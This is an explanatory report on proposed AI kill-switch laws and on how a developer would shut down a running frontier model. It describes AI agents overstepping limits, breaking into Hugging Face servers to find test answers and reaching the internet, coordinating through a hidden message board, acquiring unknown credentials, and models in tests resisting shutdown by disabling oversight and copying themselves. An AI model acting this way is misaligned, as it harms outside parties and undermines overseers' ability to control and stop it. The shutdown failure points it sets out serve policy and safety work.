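# Kill-Switch Mandates for Frontier AI: What They Would Require of Developers and Which Companies They Would Cover

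## What an AI kill switch is and how the bills came about

An AI kill switch lets people halt an artificial intelligence system that is malfunctioning or causing harm. Since 2024, lawmakers in California and in the US Congress have proposed requiring one for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some proposals would also let a government order a company to use the switch. None of the proposals was law in early December 2026.

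A frontier model runs on many machines at once, not on a single machine with one button, as the phrase "kill switch" suggests. What a switch would have to do depends on how developers build and deploy these models.

### From training to agents

A frontier model starts as a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs text and other data through the network on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the network's predictions. The developer then usually trains the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware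 can run the model.

To run a trained model, which engineers call inference, the developer loads its weights onto a group of chips. Each group can handle only a limited number of requests at a time, so the developer loads more copies onto other groups, often in several data centres and partly on machines that belong to cloud companies. People using a chatbot and businesses whose software sends requests through a programming interface all reach one of these copies. Stopping "the model" therefore means stopping every running copy and keeping new ones from starting. If the developer has published the weights, making it an open-weight model, other people can run copies on their own machines, and the developer cannot shut those down.

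Agents complicate this further. An agent is a model working in a loop with a program that executes its commands. The model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The commands often run on a different computer from the model. OpenAI runs them in "sandboxes", which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that restrict what code a model can run and whether it can affect the outside world.

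### Three things people call a kill switch

News coverage uses "kill switch" loosely. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, applies it both to an emergency shutdown under human control and to a permission control that revokes an AI system's access to the internet. These two controls act at different points, and a third kind could act on the underlying hardware.

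Stopping a model means ending inference. The developer halts the running copies, and every user and agent that depends on them loses the service. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, the most detailed of the current bills, is mainly about stopping models in this sense.

Cutting off an agent means taking away its logins, network connections or tools while the model keeps running. The agent may still produce commands, but they no longer reach important systems. Often someone other than the developer has to do this. For example, a bank that has let an agent into its payment system can revoke the agent's login without asking the company that trained the model. The Stop Rogue AI Act follows this approach. It is a House bill from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. According to Giella, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology,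 the federal standards agency, to write standards and guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant and revoke their access.

Disconnecting hardware means cutting the power or network connection to the machines running the model. Its advantage is that it does not depend on the model's software working properly. But it also stops everything else on those machines, and it works only if someone knows where all the copies are running.

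A law can require a company to have a kill switch without letting any official order its use. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote his bill that way. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, describe a switch "controlled by companies, not the government". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has one subsection that tells the Department of Homeland Security to make rules requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability, and another that lets the department order a company to act after certain incidents. A legislator who distrusts federal officials with emergency orders could still vote for a rule that companies keep the means to stop their own products. A government may also be able to halt a model without such a law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce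 Department used export controls in June 2026 to restrict access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone.

### From SB 1047 to the Hugging Face incident

California's legislature passed the first of these mandates, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. This meant stopping the training and operation of a model and any derivatives the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to maintain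 a shutdown capability.

The idea returned to national attention in July 2026, after an incident in OpenAI's testing. The company was running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards. It had still meant many of the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI reports that during training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages, and that by 26 May one had used the service to reach the internet.

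A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in the same service on 5 July did not learn of its significance. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the agents' improvised message board. The agents had a new board and a new route to the internet by 8 July. Over the next few days, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

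The agents were looking for answers to a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and at least one of them weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

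Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the evaluation runs that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July. It later quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it did not affect customers' data or the availability of its products.

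This account comes from the company at fault, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate it. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day. The dates are the most useful part of the account for judging a kill switch. OpenAI began ending the runs on the day the alarm went off, so it had the means to stop them. But the alarm came eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and the attempt in early July to close off the agents' access had failed almost at once.

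That sequence gives some support to Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who wants lawmakers to require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. Gates says that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that the debate shows how little technical knowledge some participants have, Giella reports. The July events fit the first part of that description fairly well, since the agents gained administrator-level control of computer clusters at Hugging Face and of one at OpenAI, but the agents could still be shut down. A mandate would guard against a later model that its developer could not stop so easily, and against a developer that had never built the means to stop its model.

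### The proposals of 2026

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Their statement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face incident and to the improvised use of export law against Anthropic. But the incident can hardly have inspired the original draft, because the sponsors' copy of the text carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the incident publicly.

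The statement also says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model broke out of its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's fuller account, a month later, attributes the main intrusion to a research model it never intended to release and says GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part. This affects how well the example fits H.R. 9917, which covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

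Several AI-safety groups endorsed the bill. In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. The sponsors also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. They did not give the wording of the question, and the result is weak evidence of support for any particular set of rules.

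On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. His stated reason concerned procedure more than the switch itself. He said Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate the regulatory structure, and he called it "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor. Kennedy thought Senate Republicans had no desire to do anything about AI, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026), a Fox News report.

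Two days later Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, issued an executive order calling for recommendations on independent oversight of AI companies and on a kill switch. On 23 September he named four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. One proposal then under consideration would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for frontier models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

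The recommendations came out on 18 November, the same week that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. They call for state safety standards, independent testing, and state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the shutdown mechanism they describe is a layered system of interventions rather than a simple on-off switch.

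### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

| Proposal | Duty to keep a switch | Government power to order its use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Yes | No direct order; the attorney general could go to court | Dead since Newsom's veto of September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Yes | Yes, for the Department of Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
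| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Yes | No; companies control the switch | Stalled since Paul's objection of 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No; standards for revoking agents' access | No | Pending in the House |
| California's November recommendations | Yes, as a layered system | Yes, for the state | Awaiting a bill in the legislature |

When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, they said no existing rule required developers of powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene. In early December, US law still imposed no shutdown duties for frontier models, and there were no reports of a committee vote on H.R. 9917 or a companion bill in the Senate.

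The House bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new members. In September, Kennedy had told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterm elections and probably in the lame-duck session as well.

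A new version would go before a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, which gives him a say over the agenda from January. To enact it, Democrats would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

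California may move first. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could limit what the state can do. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. That list omits shutdown capability but includes reporting and audits, which are a large part of California's plan. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep laws stricter than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast reported that there was still no matching bill text at the end of the month.

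## What the bills would require developers to be able to do

H.R. 9917 has the most detailed list of what a developer would have to be able to do to its own model. The House bill directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to write rules requiring each covered entity to maintain "a technical capability" to take four actions. A covered entity is a company that meets the bill's tests of operation, access and revenue. CISA is the part of the department that helps protect computer networks and essential services.

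A company that kept a working switch and never touched it would comply with this standing duty.

### The four actions in H.R. 9917

**Stopping inference** halts the model for everyone, including the developer's own staff, and prevents its agents from issuing new commands. But a program that an agent launched earlier on another computer may keep running, because it no longer needs the model. Someone has to find and end that program separately, and the words "stop inference" probably do not cover that work.

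**Terminating user access** shuts customers out but can leave the model running. A developer might prefer it during an investigation, when engineers need to query the model to reproduce a fault. It does little about problems that arise inside the company. Cutting off every customer would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were working in OpenAI's own training and evaluation runs. The bill does not define "user", and a rule could extend the word to employees and internal agents.

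The company would have to be able to **suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern"** when it or the Secretary identifies a risk. Blocking one account is simple, but a use pattern is harder to block because it can run across many accounts. For example, several people might each ask for one harmless-looking step of the same cyberattack, and the company would have to recognise that the steps belong together before it could block them.

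The grounds for suspension are broad. They include the risk of a covered incident, one of the serious events the bill lists, and the risk of any violation of law or of the company's terms of service. The Secretary could therefore point to an account over a fairly minor matter. This subsection would require the company to be able to act on the Secretary's view, but would not require it to do so.

To suspend access for only some users, a developer must also know which accounts to block. The export controls of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Access returned on 1 July.

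**Shut down the technology.** The bill does not define this either. It presumably means more than stopping inference, since the drafters listed the two separately. It could mean a more lasting stop. Data-centre software often restarts a copy of a model that has stopped, so a shutdown could require removing the weights from the machines and preventing any restart. It could also mean stopping more than the model. H.R. 9917 covers "artificial intelligence systems", which it defines to include software and hardware that operate autonomously by means of AI. Shutting down such a system might include stopping the program that carries out an agent's commands as well as the model that writes them.

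A company that received an emergency order under the bill would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), so it could not shut the model down by destroying it. This would keep the evidence for investigators and also leave the company able to restart the model.

The four actions do not explicitly include stopping training. Stopping inference would interrupt reinforcement learning but not the earlier training on text. This omission is a weakness if the danger appears while a model is still in development, as it did at OpenAI.

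### Measures short of shutdown

Switching off a widely used model would harm the businesses and public services that rely on it. H.R. 9917 would therefore require the Secretary to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" when writing the rule. Under such a framework, a developer would need a range of measures milder than a shutdown and would match them to the severity and immediacy of the risk.

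The framework would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident, but an emergency order would require the Secretary to determine that one has already occurred. So the graduated measures are the part of the bill that could prepare a developer to act before anyone is hurt.

Throttling is the mildest option. The developer slows the model's output, limits how much each user can ask of it, or runs it on fewer chips. An agent that is breaking into a network then takes longer over each step, which gives people more time to notice and intervene. Throttling is much less useful against harm that takes only one step, such as an answer with instructions for making a weapon.

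The developer could also disable or restrict a capability. This is easy when the capability comes from a tool attached to the model, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, because the developer can disconnect the tool. It is much harder when the model has learned the capability, because a skill such as finding security flaws is spread through the weights and has no separate part to remove. The developer can filter requests and answers or retrain the model, but filters miss things and retraining takes time. The bill uses the same phrase for both cases, and developers could not reliably comply with a rule that required them to be able to disable any capability on demand.

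The bill also lists moving work that relies on the model to a backup or an older version. This could reduce the disruption from a shutdown more than anything else on the list. A developer would have to keep an older model ready to run, with enough chips to take over the traffic. The older model would also have to be free of the fault that led to the shutdown, which is far from certain if the company trained both in much the same way. The developer also may not know what its customers use the model for. A hospital or a bank would have to test its own software with the replacement beforehand, but H.R. 9917 does not require customers to do this.

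The last two items on the list are suspending the model and shutting it down. The bill does not explain how suspending the whole model differs from stopping inference. The most likely difference is that a suspension is expected to be temporary.

The idea appeared before the bill in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams on what developers should do when a model proves dangerous after release. The paper draws on incident response in cybersecurity, where teams prepare for breaches, watch for them, contain them and then recover. It proposes a similar set of responses for AI, from restricting particular users to full shutdown. The bill's list follows the same logic and uses the paper's term, but the drafters may not have worked from it.

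O'Brien, Ee and Williams attached two conditions that H.R. 9917 lacks. They limited their proposal to models accessed through an interface that the developer or another upstream company controls, because most of the restrictions are unenforceable once the weights are public. They also wanted developers to establish in advance with their business customers that such corrections were allowed. Otherwise, a developer that throttles its model as a precaution may break its promises to the companies that depend on the model.

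The bill requires the Secretary to consider graduated measures but not to adopt them. A rule that required only the four basic actions would satisfy the bill, as long as the Secretary had considered the graduated measures.

The same is true of critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as power grids and water supplies. The Secretary must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt them, but only when writing the rule. The subsection on emergency orders does not repeat the instruction. It requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, a test that covers the severity of the danger but not the damage from switching the model off. A careful official would weigh that damage anyway, but the bill would be better if it required this when the order is issued, because officials could then find out which hospitals or utilities were using the model.

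### Binding rules first, voluntary standards later

H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary to impose the shutdown duty on companies by rule, rather than imposing it directly. The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to issue the rule and update the definitions that determine which companies and systems it covers, and would have to revisit the rule every year.

Most of the practical content would have to come from that rule. It would need to settle at least these points:

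- how quickly a developer must be able to complete each action;
- whether the duty covers copies running at cloud companies and other partners;
- what a developer must do about copies of a model whose weights it has published;
- how often the developer must test the switch, and under what conditions;
- what evidence would show that every copy had stopped.

Speed matters most, because an agent can do a great deal of damage in an hour. The bill does not specify how quickly a developer must be able to halt its model, so a developer that needed a week would still have "a technical capability" to do so in the ordinary sense of the words. After an emergency order, the company must act "as soon as practicable", including confirming that it has carried the order out.

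The bill would require a company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", with no exception for copies the company does not control. Read literally, this would be impossible for a company that had released a model's weights. The Secretary must take into account how companies make weights available, but that instruction appears with the definitions of who is covered. The bill does not specify what a company with an open-weight model would have to be able to do. A sensible rule would limit the duty to copies within the company's control, and Congress could write that limit into the bill instead of leaving it to the Secretary.

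H.R. 9917 would give CISA only 90 days to finish a rule on a technology it has never regulated in this way. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them before issuing a final one. CISA took about two years just to propose rules under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. To meet the deadline, it might copy the four actions into the rule almost word for word and leave the details for the yearly update.

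The Secretary must also publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting down a covered system. Companies could therefore face a binding duty for three months before the government publishes its advice on how to meet it. The bill does not provide for the standards to feed into the next year's rule, although that would partly explain the timing. It also does not guarantee that a company following the standards would be in compliance.

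Under one provision, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that finds in a test that its switch is broken would therefore have time to repair it, which removes one reason to avoid testing. But a developer could also legally run a frontier model for weeks without a working switch.

### SB 1047's "full shutdown"

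The duty in California's SB 1047 of 2024 was shorter and clearer in scope. Developers would have had to implement "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. H.R. 9917, by contrast, applies to companies that already offer a powerful system and earn money from it.

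The version that the California Legislature sent to Governor Newsom counted copies and modified versions of a model as derivatives. Unlike H.R. 9917, it would have required developers to be able to stop training as well. It covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so a developer that published a model's weights would not have had to be able to stop a copy that a stranger downloaded and ran at home.

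That limit became clearer as the bill was revised. As introduced in February 2024, the bill defined a full shutdown as covering a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer and storage device in a person's custody, control or possession, including machines rented remotely. Supporters of open-weight models feared that developers would be responsible for copies that other people had downloaded and altered. The final wording refers to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which gives much less reason for that fear.

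The original bill exempted developers that could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities before training a model. The final version also dropped this exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have needed the switch. This was probably an improvement, because developers find it hard to predict a model's capabilities before training it.

SB 1047 also dealt with critical infrastructure at a more useful point than H.R. 9917 does. It would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting that infrastructure, at a time when the developer had the facts of the emergency in front of it. However, "as appropriate" left the developer plenty of discretion, and the bill described no measures between full operation and full shutdown.

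The bill put a separate duty on the operators of large computing clusters, the linked chips used to train frontier models. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have needed to be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models. The operator could then have stopped a model if its developer could not or would not. This safeguard would have been weaker where a developer owned its own data centres, because the same company would have controlled both means of shutdown.

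H.R. 9917 has no equivalent requirement for companies that only rent out chips, and more recent state laws have dropped the idea too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and voluntary commitments by the think tank CSIS, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put obligations only on model developers.

In its comparison, which runs to June 2026, CSIS concluded that the kill switch had "lost traction". It had been among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it. That conclusion was soon out of date, because H.R. 9917 appeared in July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. The 2026 proposals have little existing law to build on because legislators spent the two years after the veto of SB 1047 working on safety frameworks and incident reports, and hardly any of that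 work bears on how to word a shutdown duty.

### Kennedy's bill

Public accounts of the AI Emergency Button Act give its purpose but very little of its content. In *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that the coming measure would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. Kennedy summarized the bill by saying that anyone who wants to sell an advanced AI model in the United States has "got to have a kill switch", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

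Those descriptions do not specify what the mechanism has to stop, how fast it has to act, or who has to build it. Rand Paul objected to the last of these gaps in the Senate, warning that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical applications. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked.

The effect on companies that build products on frontier models depends on whom the law binds. Suppose a software company sells doctors a program that checks prescriptions by sending them to a frontier model. If the law binds only the model's developer, the software company doesn't have to build a switch, but its program stops working whenever the developer uses one. If the law binds everyone who sells a product containing advanced AI, the software company needs its own switch. H.R. 9917 avoids most of the problem Paul raised because its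 revenue test would exempt nearly all makers of medical software. Kennedy's short description includes no such limit, so Paul's objection was fair to raise before a vote.

### California's November recommendations

Unlike the federal proposals, California's recommendations would require proof in advance. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models if needed, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report, describes developers of large AI systems as having to demonstrate that they can shut down models in an emergency.

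A demonstration is a much better test than a written assurance because a company can be wrong about its own controls, as OpenAI was when it tried to close off its agents' access in July. H.R. 9917 also provides for audits and inspections, but they come after an emergency order, when a failed switch may already have led to harm.

The recommendations are not yet a legal duty, and a bill would have to add many details, including who judges the demonstration. The obvious candidates are the independent bodies that California wants to have test models throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the advisers want the state to license these auditors and to consider assigning them to companies, so that companies do not choose their own. Assigning auditors would matter for a shutdown test because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to accept an easy test.

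A bill would also need to define a large AI system, because the demonstration is only for developers of large systems, while the state's baseline safety standards are supposed to apply to all AI companies. Finally, it would have to turn the "layered system of interventions" that Newsweek described into a list of actions. H.R. 9917's graduated measures are the closest model for that list. California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

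### The "stop" button in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has already put a stop function into law, but for a different purpose. Article 14 of its AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which are classified mainly by use and include certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The provider of such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

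Under Article 14, the person who can stop a system usually works at the organisation using it. If a program for ranking job applicants starts to behave oddly, an employee at the hiring company can stop it, but the model behind it keeps running for every other customer. Article 14 therefore gives no one the power to halt an entire frontier model, and it does not cover a frontier model just because the model is powerful. CSIS judged that SB 1047's shutdown duty went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the EU law.

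American legislators could still borrow the idea of a "safe state", because stopping some systems suddenly is dangerous. For example, an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database should finish the move or reverse it before stopping. None of the American texts requires developers to consider the condition a stopped system leaves its work in, although H.R. 9917's provision for backups comes close.

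Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments the EU agreed this year delayed this to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

### The demands compared

None of the texts in the table sets a response time in hours or minutes. Among the American bills, SB 1047 came closest to requiring an outside check. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's requirements, including shutdown capability, were subject to third-party auditing. But the bill did not specify a test that the switch had to pass.

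| Text | What must be possible | Who has the duty | Response time | Testing and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Stop inference; end user access; suspend accounts or use patterns; shut down | Covered entities | None for the standing capability | No routine test; the government verifies compliance after an emergency order |
| SB 1047, developers | Halt training, and halt models and derivatives under the developer's control | Developers of covered models | "Promptly" | Outside audits; no specified test |
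| SB 1047, computing clusters | Shut down the resources a customer uses to train or run models | Operators of large clusters | "Promptly" | No specified test |
| Kennedy's bill | Use a kill switch; actions not publicly reported | Sellers of advanced AI models | Not publicly reported | Not publicly reported |
| California recommendations | Contain risks and shut models down | Developers of large AI systems | Left to legislation | A demonstration; judge and method left to legislation |
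| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Interrupt a system and bring it to a safe halt | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None | Assessment of the system before sale; no specified shutdown test |

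## How a developer would shut down a running model, and where that fails

A developer can shut down a model that runs on machines it controls. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to two models within hours of receiving a government letter. Shutdown is harder when other companies run copies of the model, or when its agents have left work behind on outside systems. If strangers hold the weights, the developer cannot stop them from running the model.

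### One order, step by step

Suppose a company receives an emergency order to shut down its newest model. The company offers the model through a chatbot and a programming interface, runs copies in data centres in several countries, and has customers whose agents are partway through long jobs. Its engineers would probably follow much the same routine they use to withdraw any large online service.

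A developer would start at the gateway, the layer of servers that receives each request, checks who sent it and passes it to a copy of the model. They would change the gateway's settings so that it refuses every request for that model. Customers would notice at once. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, the programmer Simon Willison logged one last successful request before the interface began returning error 404 ("not found"), according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. This step does not stop traffic that bypasses the gateway. Staff tools and test systems often connect to a model directly, and a large customer may have a dedicated connection.

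Revoking customers' keys gives some protection if the engineers have missed a route to the model. A key is a long password that a customer's software sends with each request. One key usually works for all of a company's models, so revoking it would also cut the customer off from models the company has not been ordered to stop. The engineers would more likely remove only the one model from the list each key can access.

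Even then, servers often store a temporary record that a key is valid, and the key keeps working until that record expires. The company may also have no record of some keys. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), cites signs that agents in testing have acquired credentials unknown to their operators.

Closing the gateway does not stop jobs that are already running. An agent's job may have hours left, and the program that relays its commands may sit inside the data centre, where the gateway has no effect on it. Engineers normally let running jobs finish before they take a service down. In an emergency they would stop them immediately, which requires a register of every job, who started it and which machines it is using.

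Some companies sell tools for shutting down AI agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). At a ServiceNow demonstration that Fortune (2026) describes, one button revoked an agent's permissions, traced its actions across every system it had touched and opened a security incident. Tools like these work only on agents registered with them, so they would not cover an agent that an employee set up privately.

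The engineers would then stop inference by ending the serving processes, the programs that hold the weights in the chips' memory and compute the answers. Control software can stop these programs across a cluster of machines, so the engineers can send one command per cluster instead of one per copy of the model. They need a complete list of clusters, including small ones used for tests or a single customer, and an administrator's login that works in every region.

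A network fault or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account can put a region out of reach. Someone at the data centre would then have to disconnect the machines by hand. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable".

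Killing a model's processes is not enough if the control software starts them again. The software keeps a target number of copies running and replaces any that stop, whether they crashed or an engineer killed them. Engineers therefore need to set the target to zero before they kill anything. They also need to turn off scheduled jobs and the release system that installs new versions, since either could restart the model.

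That leaves the weights, which may be in central storage, on the serving machines, in backups and in researchers' own folders. The engineers would withdraw permission to read the files. If the company encrypts its weights, it can also withhold the decryption key so that nobody can load the encrypted copies. H.R. 9917 would require the company to preserve the weights after an order, so it could not delete every copy. The most likely failure at this step is an unencrypted copy that someone made for an experiment and saved under another name.

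Finally, the company has to check that no copy of the model is still running. The engineers can send test requests through every known route, compare the running programs with the company's inventory, and look at the load and power use of the chips. They would need to explain any group of chips working at full power with no job to account for it. None of these checks would find a copy on a machine the company does not know about. The government's checks under the House bill, by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review", could miss it too.

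Beginning a shutdown is also different from completing it. OpenAI has said that on 19 July it began ending the evaluation runs behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) sent a letter asking when the company had "fully" stopped the agent's activities and requested answers by 24 August. A shutdown rule would need to require developers to report both when a shutdown began and when it was complete.

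### How much the June suspension proves

The best evidence that a developer can carry out such an order is Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It disabled the models the same day, less than seven hours later. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's other models kept working.

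This was a real order with no notice, which makes it a better test than a drill. But Anthropic described removing users' access and did not say whether it had also ended the serving processes. A company can refuse every request while the model stays loaded on its chips. Nothing was going wrong inside Anthropic's systems at the time either, so its engineers could trust their logs and logins. They might not be able to do that in the kind of incident the bills are meant for.

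Access to Mythos 5 was restored from 26 June, but only to roughly 100 approved US organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had been unable to bar foreign nationals without barring everyone. Admitting a short list of known organisations is much easier than identifying barred users among hundreds of millions, so officials who want a partial suspension would do well to write the order as a list of approved organisations.

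### Are there too many copies to stop?

Some critics doubt the idea of a kill switch because a big service has no single off button and there would be thousands of entities to kill. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that reducing a web of interconnected technologies to one switch is "reductive".

The number of copies is the weak part of this objection, because developers do not start thousands of copies by hand and would not stop them that way. They replace every copy of a model when they install a new version, and they routinely withdraw old models. In July, GitHub (2026), Microsoft's software site, announced that it would drop six models from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September. Companies also suspend individual accounts. Anthropic's statement describes monitoring meant to detect and shut down successful attempts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

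Some companies rehearse shutdowns. Before closing its GitHub Models service on 30 July, GitHub (2026) scheduled two "brownouts", short periods in which requests would return errors. Customers could use these to find out which of their programs depended on the service. A developer could also use brownouts to test a shutdown capability, although this would interrupt service for paying customers.

Routine withdrawals are only partly comparable to an emergency shutdown, because they come with weeks of notice and sometimes with exceptions. GitHub, for example, kept one of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for individual subscribers on annual plans. A reseller that drops a model also doesn't stop the copies that the developer runs for everyone else.

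In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says she expects opposition to H.R. 9917 because a kill switch is "not a simple task" to build and some existing systems lack one. She adds that some businesses already ask for similar controls in their contracts with AI vendors. Her doubts are more convincing for the bill's narrower measures, such as disabling one capability, than for stopping a model outright, which Anthropic came close to doing in an evening.

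The objection is much stronger if it is based on the number of organisations running the model rather than the number of copies. One team with one set of controls can stop ten thousand copies more easily than it can persuade ten companies to stop one copy each. The hard cases below depend mostly on who controls the machines.

### Data centres that keep running

Large services can keep running after losing a whole data centre. If one site fails, the gateway sends its traffic to another, where control software may start extra copies of the model to handle the load. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, warns that these features, which banks and exchanges demand, can weaken a kill switch. A team that stops a model one site at a time may only shift its traffic to the sites still running.

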